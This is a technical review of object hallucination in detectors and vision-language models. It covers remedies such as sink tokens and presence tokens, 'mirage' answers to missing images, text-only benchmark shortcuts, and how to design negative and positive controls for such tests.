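In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation*, published two years earlier, Mumuni and Mumuni (2024) described what Grounding DINO's false boxes look like. They wanted to label specialised images automatically, such as brain scans and photographs of diseased coffee leaves. Grounding DINO would find the target from a short description, and a second model would trace its outline. To study the errors, they also used descriptions that matched nothing in the picture. Even the meaningless filler text "lorem ipsum" produced several boxes.

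The false boxes tended to be large, and one of the highest-scoring boxes often enclosed the entire image. Many false boxes also scored higher than the correct boxes the detector drew when the description matched something, so no score threshold could separate false boxes from correct ones. Mumuni and Mumuni argue that the detector's task is set up as if the described thing is always somewhere in the picture, so when no small region fits, a large region containing most of the objects becomes the most plausible answer. They did not examine the model's internal workings to test this.

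They addressed this by discarding boxes above a set size. For one coffee-leaf disease, they rejected every box that covered more than 12% of the image, and the overlap between the traced regions and the real ones rose from 0.09 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Skin lesions can fill most of a photograph, so they had to set that limit at 90%, and the overlap rose only from 0.58 to 0.78. The method requires the user to know that the target is small, and it can't remove a small false box. It also would have done little to prevent the false tractor detection, since a real tractor could easily take up as much of a photograph as a dog does. The overlap scores come from images that contain a target, so they don't measure how often the filter returns nothing when there is no target.

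### Giving the attention somewhere else to go

Ruis and colleagues instead changed the prompt by adding *sink tokens*, which don't name any object, and had the detector treat them as extra classes. When an image region matches none of the real classes, the detector can then assign the region's weight to the sinks. The program discards any box that the detector labels with a sink. The method needs no retraining and only a few lines of code.

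If eight sinks, each with a score of 0, are added to the earlier patch that scored −3 for "tractor", the weight of "tractor" falls from 100% to about 0.6%. If the user asks for a dog instead, and a region that shows the dog scores 4 for "dog", that word still gets 87% of the weight. A good sink therefore has to score higher than absent classes but lower than present ones.

The best kind of sink varied by detector. Random numbers worked best for the original Grounding DINO, the average of all the words in the vocabulary for GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO, and a short string of brackets for LLMDet. Trying the options on 64 images was enough to predict which would do well on LVIS. With LLMDet Swin-T, most of the benefit came from the first eight sinks, and 24 gave the best result. Training the sinks did not improve on these simple choices.

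| Detector | AP, limit of 0.05, without sinks | With sinks | AP, no limit, without sinks | With sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP Swin-T | 0.180 | 0.229 | 0.333 | 0.302 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.396 | 0.359 |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.148 | 0.306 | 0.407 | 0.426 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.464 | 0.448 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.125 | 0.349 | 0.466 | 0.499 |
| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.218 | 0.318 | 0.488 | 0.502 |

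All six detectors improved under the limit, and all three versions of LLMDet slightly exceeded OV-DINO's 0.316. At a stricter limit of 0.01, OV-DINO was still ahead, with 0.274 against 0.223 for the best detector with sinks. The researchers say their method almost completely solves the problem, but that seems too generous for the original Grounding DINO, which still lost more than half of its AP under the limit even with sinks.

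GLIP, Grounding DINO and LLMDet Swin-T also lost some AP when there was no limit, mainly because real objects with low scores can fall below the threshold once the sinks are in the prompt. In one photograph, LLMDet Swin-T no longer reported one of the bicycles. Some losses were larger on a version of POPE that the researchers adapted for detectors. On that benchmark, LLMDet Swin-T fell from 0.590 to 0.519 without a limit but rose from 0.278 to 0.417 under the limit of 0.05.

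The errors that remain are mostly confusable objects, such as a Labrador reported as a cocker spaniel or an ordinary pumpkin reported as a jack-o'-lantern. Late-interaction detectors make these mistakes too. *The Devil is in the Fine-Grained Details*, a 2024 benchmark of details such as colour, pattern and material, found that open-vocabulary detectors have difficulty rejecting descriptions that are nearly right. Sinks can't do much about this, because a Labrador matches "cocker spaniel" better than it matches a token that means nothing.

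The best evidence that attention causes the false tractor detections is that sinks improve the results without changing the detector's weights. The attention maps also changed as expected, with almost no attention left on "tractor". But sinks both absorb attention in the fusion layers and compete with "tractor" at the end as possible labels for a box. The AP figures combine these two effects, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement comes from attention alone.

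Two other remedies did less well. Switching off the attention heads that responded most to absent classes reduced the errors by less than the sinks did and lost more real detections. The researchers also tried pasting a small picture of a tractor into the margin of the photograph, so that the prompt had something to match, then ignoring the box around it. This removed false boxes on prominent objects but not on small ones, and it requires an example picture of every target.

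### Training a detector to recognise absence

The alternative is to train the detector on prompts for absent objects. Ruis and colleagues doubt that this can work on a large scale, because there are too many combinations of pictures and absent classes. Their best evidence comes from Grounding DINO, which had trained on COCO. Under the limit of 0.05, it kept 76% of its AP on the adapted POPE, which uses COCO's classes, but 25% on LVIS, which has a much longer list of classes for the same collection of photographs. Later versions of Grounding DINO trained on many more absent classes, but the researchers still found errors easily, including a red panda reported as Jenga blocks.

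SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, suggests that they are too pessimistic. It also uses attention to mix the prompt into the image features, but it scored 0.82 on the test by Carion and colleagues, where LLMDet scored 0.21 and people scored 0.94. One difference is a *presence token*, a separate part of the model that estimates whether the target is anywhere in the image. SAM 3 multiplies this estimate by the score of each candidate:

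final score = p(target is in the image) × p(candidate matches, if the target is in the image)

If the prompt is "tractor", a dog may be the best match in the picture and score 0.9. If the presence token gives a 5% probability that the picture contains a tractor, the dog's final score is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The detector can therefore return "none" without scoring each region low separately.

The other difference is the training data. In 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in the main set, the phrase names something that isn't in the image. Some of these phrases are *hard negatives*, which had fooled an earlier version of SAM 3. In shorter training runs, going from no hard negatives to 30 per image raised the Matthews coefficient from 0.44 to 0.68. In a separate set of runs, adding the presence token raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. The two comparisons started from different models, so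 the gains are not strictly comparable, but training on phrases that name absent objects clearly made a large difference.

Few developers can match a training set with 4 million different phrases. The test also probably favours SAM 3, because the same team created it by a similar process. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 struggles with unfamiliar specialised concepts, such as medical terms and types of aircraft. It also makes false reports on everyday searches. *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (2026) tested a robot that searched its stored images for objects, some of which were absent. Methods that did not check the images reported nearly every absent object as found. With SAM 3 as a check, the false-positive rate fell to between about 8% and 22%, depending on the method.

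## Detections reported when no image was supplied

In the tests described so far, the model always had a picture, so something in it, such as a batting helmet that looked like a cap, could have contributed to a false report. Removing the picture rules this out. If a model describes a chest X-ray that nobody sent, every detail must come from the text of the prompt or from the model's training. Researchers call a confident description of an image the model never received a *mirage*.

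The share of answers that are mirages is not a false-positive rate, because a mirage can describe a missing image without reporting a target in it. When asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 wrote a structured radiology report with no abnormal findings.

### Phantom-0

The term comes from *Mirage*, a Stanford preprint by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues from March 2026. Its test, Phantom-0, consists of 200 questions about images, with no images supplied. The questions are split evenly across 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwriting, and most presuppose an image. Asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

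GPT-5 also served as the judge. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed any uncertainty. The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers then added an instruction, similar to those common in evaluations, to base statements on the visual evidence. The mirage rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models, presumably because the instruction implies that there is visual evidence.

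These rates are for models accessed through their programming interfaces. The companies' chat apps flagged missing images more often, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised their mirage rates to similar levels.

The judging method may also inflate the rates. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used the same judging instructions with a different judge, GPT-4o mini, and compared its verdicts with human labels for 420 answers. GPT-4o mini flagged 96% of the answers that humans had labeled as mirages, but only 48% of the answers it flagged had that label. Their test used blank and mismatched pictures as well as correct ones, and the judge was given only the answer, so it could flag a truthful description of a mismatched picture. Phantom-0 has no pictures to describe truthfully, so the overcount is probably smaller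 there.

### Invented diagnoses and failed uploads

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were both among the most common responses, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Common diagnoses of disease included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

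The bias towards disease may come from the images and text used in training, since people photograph a mole or prepare a pathology slide mostly when they suspect a problem. The request also asked for a "final diagnosis" and falsely stated that an image was attached, so the results don't measure how often Gemini would invent a disease if asked more neutrally.

The false statement is realistic, though, when a program that passes scans to a model records an attachment and then loses the file. If the model replied that it had received nothing, someone could send the scan again. A mirage hides the failure because the answer looks like any other. In an interview for Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, Asadi warned that a model may not tell the user when a few images in a large batch are missing or corrupt.

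Damaged images can cause a similar problem. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) tested MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, on images with increasing amounts of blur or noise. MedGemma almost never declined to answer about skin lesions. For retinal photographs it had classified correctly when intact, it still answered in 16.0% of cases at the study's breaking point for blur and 64.8% at the breaking point for noise.

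*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan and Yadav, 2026) reports a partly different pattern in three frontier VLMs. The models tended to abstain when the image or text evidence was absent, but tried to interpret degraded or contradictory evidence. Under standard prompts, however, they rarely abstained.

### Later models with blank or mismatched pictures

In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested later models in June 2026. They paired each question in turn with its correct picture, a black picture, a wrong picture of the same kind and a wrong picture of a different kind. One prompt asked for a direct answer with no explanation. Another also asked the model to classify the picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank.

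Their published mirage rates divide by all trials, including the quarter with the correct picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The table divides by the trials with unsuitable pictures instead:

| Model | Answered without any sign of doubt | Classified the picture as related |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.5% | 80.9% |

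The figures in the first column are probably too high, because they depend on GPT-4o mini detecting doubt in the answers, and the prompt left little room to express any. But the gap between the columns suggests that the three larger models can often recognise an unsuitable picture if the prompt asks about it. These figures are not comparable with the Phantom-0 rates, so they don't show whether newer models produce fewer mirages when the image is missing.

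Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to training. Training data normally pair each question with its correct picture, so a model gets no practice at declining when the picture is missing. It may also lose little by ignoring pictures. If A is the answer, Q the question and V the picture, the smallest possible increase in average training loss from ignoring the picture is

H(A|Q) − H(A|Q, V)

Here H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time and the picture always settles it, using the picture removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty per question, compared with 1 bit when yes and no are equally common. The more predictable the answers, the less the model gains from using the picture.

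Their experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B fit this account. The original model produced mirages for 44.7% of blank and mismatched pictures. Fine-tuning it only on questions with the correct picture raised this to 96.4%. Adding blank and mismatched pictures to the training data, with refusal as the right answer, lowered it to 6.1%. But the model then refused to answer 22.2% of questions with the correct picture, up from 1.6%.

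These rates can be converted to d', a measure of how well the model tells the correct picture from others, by counting an answer as a "yes" and the correct picture as the target. The retrained model clearly improved on blank pictures, never producing a mirage for one. For wrong pictures of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, d' fell from about 2.5 to 1.7. The model produced fewer mirages for these pictures because it declined to answer more often, not because it had become better at recognising them.

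### High scores without pictures

Models can also answer many benchmark questions correctly without the pictures. Asadi and colleagues define a *mirage score* for each model and benchmark:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MMMU-Pro, for example, has 1,730 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-5.1 answered 829 of them (47.9%) correctly without the images and 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is the ratio of the two, 47.9/76.0, or 63%. The four tested models had average mirage scores between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks.

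The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. Random guessing among four options gives an accuracy of 25%, so a model that scores 76.0% with images would have a mirage score of 33% if it only guessed without them. Subtracting 25 points from GPT-5.1's accuracies with and without images lowers its mirage score from 63% to 45%. The correction matters even more for yes-or-no questions.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, it scored 32.1% without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

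Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without images and found large differences between benchmarks. Average accuracy on MedXpertQA was 41% without images and 43% with them. On DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, it was 12% without images and 89% with them. When images were missing, the models declined to answer 43% of the time on DocVQA and 3% of the time on MedXpertQA. GPT-5.5 contributed little to the accuracy averages because it returned nothing for 79% of the questions without images.

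### A chest X-ray model without X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 of the training questions and answers. On test questions that were not in its training data, it outscored every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

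The model must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and options, such as which kinds of option tend to be right. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read chest X-rays. The result also doesn't mean that a text-only model knows more about chest X-rays than the radiologists and the frontier VLMs, because they had no comparable training on 100,000 examples of the test's style.

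Even without special training, a model can score well above chance from the answer options alone. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol saw only the options for text-based exam questions and chose the correct one 42.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some wrong options may have contained a visible mistake, such as a faulty justification.

Other X-ray tests are harder to answer from text alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models on whether particular findings were present. A text-only version of MedGemma scored 57.5%, compared with 72.2% for a model that used only the image. The text-only model, a control, had not trained on the benchmark's patterns, which may explain some of the difference from the ReXVQA result.

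### Telling a model to guess

Benchmark designers often remove the image and ask a model to guess, to find questions that can be answered without it. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 this way and also by asking the ordinary question without mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower with this prompt in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

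They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the facts in the question when told to guess, but also draws on patterns it learned from similar questions when it behaves as if it has an image. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which supports this explanation. But the guessing prompt also required a written reason and still included instructions to use the image. These conflicting instructions could have caused the drop in accuracy. They also tested only GPT-5.1 with the guessing prompt.

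If guessing misses some questions that a model can answer without the picture, a benchmark filtered this way will still contain them. Asadi and colleagues propose *B-Clean*, which gives the models under comparison the ordinary questions without pictures and removes every question that at least one model gets right. With three models, it removed 74% to 77% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, MedXpertQA and MicroVQA.

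Ahmed and colleagues point out that one lucky guess is enough for B-Clean to remove a question. In their test, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, while independent guessing would have produced at least one correct answer on 70%. Chance explains less of the original result, in which B-Clean removed 75% of the questions from MMMU-Pro. Three models guessing independently among four options would remove 1 − 0.75³ = 58%.

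B-Clean is also a biased test of vision. It keeps only questions that every model got wrong from the text alone, so it favours questions whose text points to a wrong answer. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues say that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

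### Does the model use an image it receives?

A model that invents an answer without an image may still use an image when it receives one. Without an image, it can only rely on its expectations, but an image may override them. The jump from 12% to 89% on DocVQA would be impossible if the models ignored the documents. Asadi and colleagues likewise say they don't claim that models never use images.

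Comparing overall accuracy with and without the image can also hide changes that cancel out. *JMed48k* (2026) therefore sorts each model's answers to 2,579 Japanese medical exam questions into four groups: right both times, right only with the image, right only without it, and wrong both times. Even an answer that is right both times doesn't show whether the model used the image. A model that answers that a banana is yellow with and without the photograph may still have used the photograph, which matched the expected color.

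In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside the model when an image is present. They first compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without the image. They labelled the answer with the image "mirage-like" if both answers gave the same result in similar words (word-overlap similarity above 0.7), and "non-mirage-like" if the model without the image said that it needed one. They excluded the remaining cases as ambiguous.

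They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's internal activity. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they reworded each question four times and looked for questions where some versions produced a mirage-like answer and others did not. Across three benchmarks, the basic probe was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, where guessing would score 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the answers scored 65% and 52%. The internal activity therefore seems to carry a little information about the label beyond what the answers' wording carries.

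Another probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image and reached 92% and 77%. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because the label depends on what the model does without the image. If the activity without the image reflects whether the model is about to refuse, the probe could predict the label without detecting how the model uses the image.

The label is the method's main weakness. The banana answer would count as mirage-like even if the model had examined the photograph carefully, and a model that asks for a missing image may still ignore the image when it gets one. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that the label is only a proxy and that their findings are correlational. They also hypothesize that some mirages involve a false internal picture while others come straight from the text. Testing this would require changing the internal activity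 and observing whether the answers change.

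## How to build negative controls

A negative control is a test case that does not contain the target, so any report of the target is an error. Before using a picture this way, a tester has to write down what counts as the target and confirm that it is absent without relying on the system under test. A missing label is not enough, because a picture can contain a tractor that nobody labelled.

### From no image to an edited photograph

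There are six main kinds of image control. Suppose the target is a tractor:

| Control | Example | What a false report suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No image | The prompt alone | The system answers from the prompt and its training |
| Blank or noise image | A grey rectangle | It doesn't check that the image has any content |
| Unrelated photograph | A dog on a sofa | It applies the requested name to whatever is there |
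| Matched scene | A farmyard without a tractor | A suitable setting is enough |
| Confusable object | A farmyard with a combine harvester | Resemblance is enough |
| Target removed | A photograph with its tractor edited out | The rest of that picture is enough |

The first control works only for VLMs, because a detector needs a picture to run.

Passing easy controls is weak evidence that a system will pass hard ones, because a sofa gives much less evidence for a tractor than a farmyard does. Suppose the evidence from unrelated photographs averages three standard deviations below the system's cut-off, and the evidence from farmyards averages one, so that the false-positive rates are 0.13% and 16%. In a test with 100 photographs of each kind, the system would most likely make no errors on the unrelated ones and about 16 on the farmyards. Failing an easy control is more informative than passing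 one, as with the detector that reported a tractor in a picture of a dog.

Removing the target from an image gives the closest comparison, because both versions share the same background, light and camera. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) used thousands of such pairs to train simple classifiers that predict from a VLM's internal activity whether the target is present. One classifier was given only the model's initial representation of the target's name, before any contact with the image. Its AUC was 0.5000, exactly chance, because each name appeared equally often with and without its object. In an unpaired test, the name alone can predict the answer, since "yes" is a good guess for "person" if most of the photographs show people.

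### Controls on the prompt

A tester can also keep the same photograph and change the question. If a VLM reports a nonexistent tractor when asked "Where is the tractor?", the tester can ask a neutral question, such as "Is there a tractor?" If the VLM falsely reports a tractor both times, the presupposition in the first question can't be the only cause. If only the leading question produces false reports across many photographs, the wording is the likely cause.

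Testers can also ask the system to find a *decoy*, an object they know is absent. The unmatched phrases that Mumuni and Mumuni gave Grounding DINO, such as "pink stain" and "blue mask", were in effect decoys. A decoy also works on a photograph where nobody knows whether the real target is present. But it has to suit the scene about as well as the target does, because a system that correctly reports no grand piano in a farmyard may still report a tractor that isn't there.

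A new prompt often changes more than one thing. Guo, Fayyaz and Peng tested whether Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemma 4 26B answered better when a second prompt told them to check that the target was there. Since any second look might help, they also tried a prompt that only asked the model to inspect the image carefully. That prompt helped less, so the instruction to check for the target seems to matter.

### Why positive controls are needed

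A system that always answers "no" passes every negative control. *Positive controls*, which are images that contain the target, catch this failure. They also test whether the system can detect the target in the kind of image being analyzed. If it can't find a distant tractor that is there, its "no" on a similar image is no evidence that a distant tractor is absent.

Positive controls should match the negative controls in setting, image quality and prompt, and should include targets as small and as partly hidden as those in real use. Close-ups of tractors would give a high hit rate, but that rate would be a poor guide to how well the model finds tractors in aerial photographs of farms.

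### POPE and the yes-or-no test

The standard test of this kind is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues presented in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). They designed it because the existing method, counting absent objects in captions, gave unstable results. When they asked the VLM LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", its answers were longer and the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

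POPE replaces captions with the question "Is there a [object] in the image?" The researchers took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, three about objects that COCO's labels list and three about objects they don't. There are three versions of the test, each with 1,500 questions of either kind. The photographs and the questions about present objects stay the same, while the absent objects change:

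- In the *random* version, a program draws them at random from the classes not labelled in the photograph.
- In the *popular* version, it takes the classes that are most common in the whole collection but not labelled in this photograph.
- In the *adversarial* version, it takes the unlabelled classes that most often appear alongside the objects in the photograph. For a dining table with plates, that might be a chair, a cup and a fork.

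The last two versions came from a study of captions written by four VLMs. Roughly half of the objects the models invented were among COCO's ten most common classes. In photographs of dining tables, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten classes that most often appear with a dining table.

The 2023 scores are now history. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to practically everything, and LLaVA to at least 95% of the questions. InstructBLIP did best. The table shows its false-positive rates beside those of two newer models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025, all with POPE's original labels:

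| Version | InstructBLIP | Ovis2-1B | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.5% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Popular | 31.2% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| Adversarial | 44.6% | 14.9% | 24.7% |

The two newer models look equally good on random objects, but one makes far more false reports on adversarial objects. The difference remains after the labels are corrected, when the average false-report rates over the three versions are 9.1% and 14.4%.

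POPE's main score hides some of this. It is the F1 score, which combines precision (here the share of yes answers that are correct) with the hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

If half the test images contain the target, a model that always answers yes has a precision of 50% and a hit rate of 100%. Its F1 is therefore 66.7%, while an equally useless model that always answers no has an F1 of 0.

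The same quirk weakens the evidence that POPE is stable. Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA the questions in four different wordings, and its F1 stayed between 66.67% and 68.65%. But a model that nearly always answers yes will score close to 66.7% with any wording. Their comparison of answers with captions is more convincing. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered no for 1,445 and mentioned five.

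*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an expanded version of POPE, with 27,000 questions about photographs from three collections. POPE has also become easy for many models. Neuhaus and Hein found that many of the models they tested answered correctly more than 90% of the time, both when the object was present and when it was absent. They recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B.

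### NOPE and questions that assume the object

POPE's questions are neutral. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) used questions that assume the object is present, such as "Where is the spoon?", when the right answer is "nowhere" or "none". Only about 0.4% of the questions in existing visual question-answering datasets had such an answer, so the team generated 29,500 new ones.

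One study first had ChatGPT use a photograph's caption to write whole questions about objects missing from the photograph. Three people checked a sample of 150 and judged only about half of them valid. Some questions were about objects in the picture, and others named no object, such as "What is not included in this image?" The study then had ChatGPT list objects that the caption did not mention and reword human-written questions to ask about them. About 92% of a second sample of 150 were valid. At that rate, the full set would still contain more than 2,000 faulty questions.

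All ten models in the study scored below 10% across NOPE and similar questions from older datasets, and the best score on NOPE's own questions was 5.1%. These figures overstate the problem, because the scoring program accepted only a short list of answers, such as "none" and "nowhere", and gave zero to the reply "There is no spoon in the picture". The scores alone therefore don't distinguish fabricated detections from correct answers in the wrong form.

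In NOPE, models trained on visual question answering did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene than when it was loosely related or unrelated. The scoring rule was the same for all three groups, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. NOPE's questions with ordinary answers come from other datasets with different photographs, so they are poorly matched positive controls.

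### MERLIM and correct answers without visual support

A correct report can be a lucky guess. To look for such guesses, Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023), in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, removed one object at a time from COCO photographs and used an automatic *inpainting* tool to fill each gap to match its surroundings. They made 31,373 edited images from 4,183 originals. In 5,608 of the edited images, the removed object was the only one of its class.

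One photograph showed a small tennis racquet near a child's leg. InstructBLIP correctly listed the racquet among the objects in the picture, but listed it again after the racquet was edited out. Villa and colleagues call the first answer a *hidden hallucination*, a correct answer with no visual basis. A test with only the original photograph would have scored it as a hit.

The pair shows only that InstructBLIP would have reported a racquet even without one in the image. As with the yellow banana, the model may still have used the evidence when it was there. The practical problem is the same for someone who relies on the answer, because the model reports a racquet whether or not one is there.

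The study compared 11 models, all now old. Five produced the most precise object lists, with precision near or above 50% on the original images. On the edited images, their precision fell by about 8 points on average, the largest drop in the group. So some of their lead came from objects they would have named whether or not the image showed them.

Another part of the test used yes-or-no questions such as "Does the child have a tennis racquet?", along with negated versions. On one set of edited images, Kosmos-2 was right on 4% of the plain questions and 94% of the negated ones, as you would expect from a model that says yes to almost everything. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the reverse, with 77% and 5%. It may have tended to answer no, or it may have detected that the objects were missing and ignored the word "not". Without the negated questions, Qwen-VL-Chat would have looked much better than Kosmos-2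 at detecting absence.

### How a control fails

**Some negative controls contain the target.** Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling of POPE shows that this is more common in harder controls. In the random version, 0.3% of the supposedly absent objects were in the photograph and 1.3% were unclear. In the adversarial version, 2.2% were in the photograph and 7.3% were unclear. An object that usually appears in a type of scene is more likely to be somewhere in the photograph, such as chairs behind a tennis player or a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw.

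Small label errors matter when the real false-positive rate is also small. Take a system with a false-positive rate of 1% and a hit rate of 90%. If 2.2% of the negative controls do contain the target, the measured rate is

0.978 × 1% + 0.022 × 90% = 3.0%

or three times the true one. Errors in the positive labels matter too. Correcting both kinds moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth place among 17 models on average F1, and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on making VLMs faster, gives a newer example. Of 234 answers that POPE's labels marked as wrong, the corrected labels made 137 right and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. The better the system, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from the labels.

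**A machine supplied the label.** Li, Du and colleagues also built a version of POPE with labels from SEEM, an automatic image-segmentation tool. InstructBLIP's false-positive rate on the adversarial questions was 71% with those labels and 45% with COCO's human labels. The researchers think SEEM's finer categories made the questions harder. Objects that SEEM missed could also have raised the rate. HalluScope has a further weakness because one of the models it tests helped decide which objects were absent.

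**The edit leaves traces.** A blurred patch or a leftover shadow can hint at the missing object or reveal that the picture is a negative control. For Qwen3-VL-30B, the best classifier by Guo, Fayyaz and Peng had an AUC of 0.9988 on photographs from the collection it was trained on, but 0.81 on pairs from another collection. Only the target-absent pictures had an object edited out, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the editing. The tester could check this with a *sham edit*, which removes a different object of similar size from the target-present photograph so that both versions carry traces.

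**A generated image can differ from its specification or from a photograph.** The synthetic images in Ghost-100 were supposed to lack the target or make it unreadable "by construction". Jiang and colleagues later checked their quality and whether they followed the design. For images meant to lack an object, GPT-4o mini had to confirm that the object was missing and that the scene suggested it. Only 717 of the 800 images met all the criteria. The pass rates for each category imply that 35 of the 83 failures were among the 200 images meant to lack an object.

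An image can fail the check because the object is visible or because the scene suggests it too weakly. The checker is also a VLM, so a scene designed to make VLMs invent an object could fool it too. People should therefore check at least a sample of the images. Even an image that passes may have odd lighting or textures that change how a model responds, so a rate measured on synthetic images needs to be confirmed on photographs.

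Many VLMs were trained on COCO photographs, which most of these tests also use. If a model has memorized which objects are in a photograph, the test will underestimate its false-positive rate. If the tester has edited an object out, the test can overestimate the rate, because a model that memorized the original may still report the object. New photographs avoid both errors.

**The grader makes mistakes.** For PVFH-Bench, Wang and colleagues had people judge 200 replies without seeing the grades from Qwen3.5-Flash, the automatic grader. The 95.5% agreement between them is good enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 40% from one of 75%, but not to measure a rate of 2%. Ghost-100's severity grader receives the prompt and the reply but not the image. This prevents it from hallucinating objects in the image, but also means it can't detect when a supposedly absent object is visible.

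### Why ordinary COCO and LVIS scores hide the problem

Detectors are usually scored by average precision (AP) on COCO or LVIS. Ruis and colleagues point out that images without any of the target classes are rare in these datasets. Testers also commonly give a text-prompted detector all 80 COCO class names at once, so the prompt nearly always names something in the image. This hides the errors that early-fusion detectors make when the prompt names nothing in the image.

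AP also depends on the ranking of the boxes rather than the number of false ones. Suppose a detector finds both helmets in a test set, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and also draws 1,000 false boxes on empty photographs, each with a score of 0.5. Both real helmets rank above every false one, so precision is 100% at each of them and AP is a perfect 1.0. A user who set the threshold at 0.4 would still get all 1,000 false detections along with the two real ones.

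The usual LVIS scoring also ignores boxes for any class that nobody checked for in a given photograph, so a false helmet detection there doesn't lower the score.

### A test for a red helmet in drone photographs

Suppose a mountain rescue team wants to know whether a VLM can search drone photographs for a missing climber's red helmet. The team first defines the target, for example as a real helmet with a mostly red shell, at least 20 pixels wide in the original photograph. Orange helmets and red caps don't count.

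The team then visits 100 places like those it searches and takes four photographs from the same position at each:

| On the ground | Purpose |
|---|---|
| A red helmet | Positive control |
| Nothing | Matched scene with the target removed |
| A white helmet | Confusable object with the right shape |
| A red bucket | Confusable object with the right colour |

Physically removing the helmet from the scene leaves no editing traces in the photograph. The order of the four photographs should vary from place to place, so that changes in the light don't always coincide with the helmet's presence. Two people who haven't seen the system's answers then check every photograph for stray red helmets, such as one on a passing cyclist, and drop the places where they can't agree. A few blank images and indoor photographs serve as easy controls.

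Each photograph goes to the model with three prompts, all of which end with "Reply with its position, or 'none'":

- Neutral: "Is there a red helmet in this photograph?"
- Leading: "Where is the red helmet in this photograph?"
- Decoy: "Is there a yellow rucksack in this photograph?", after the labellers have confirmed that there is none.

This makes 1,200 trials. The shared ending keeps the reply format constant, but it also makes the leading question less leading by allowing "none". If a team expects its members to leave out that ending, it should test that version too. An open-vocabulary detector needs only the phrases "red helmet" and "yellow rucksack", since its prompts have no leading version.

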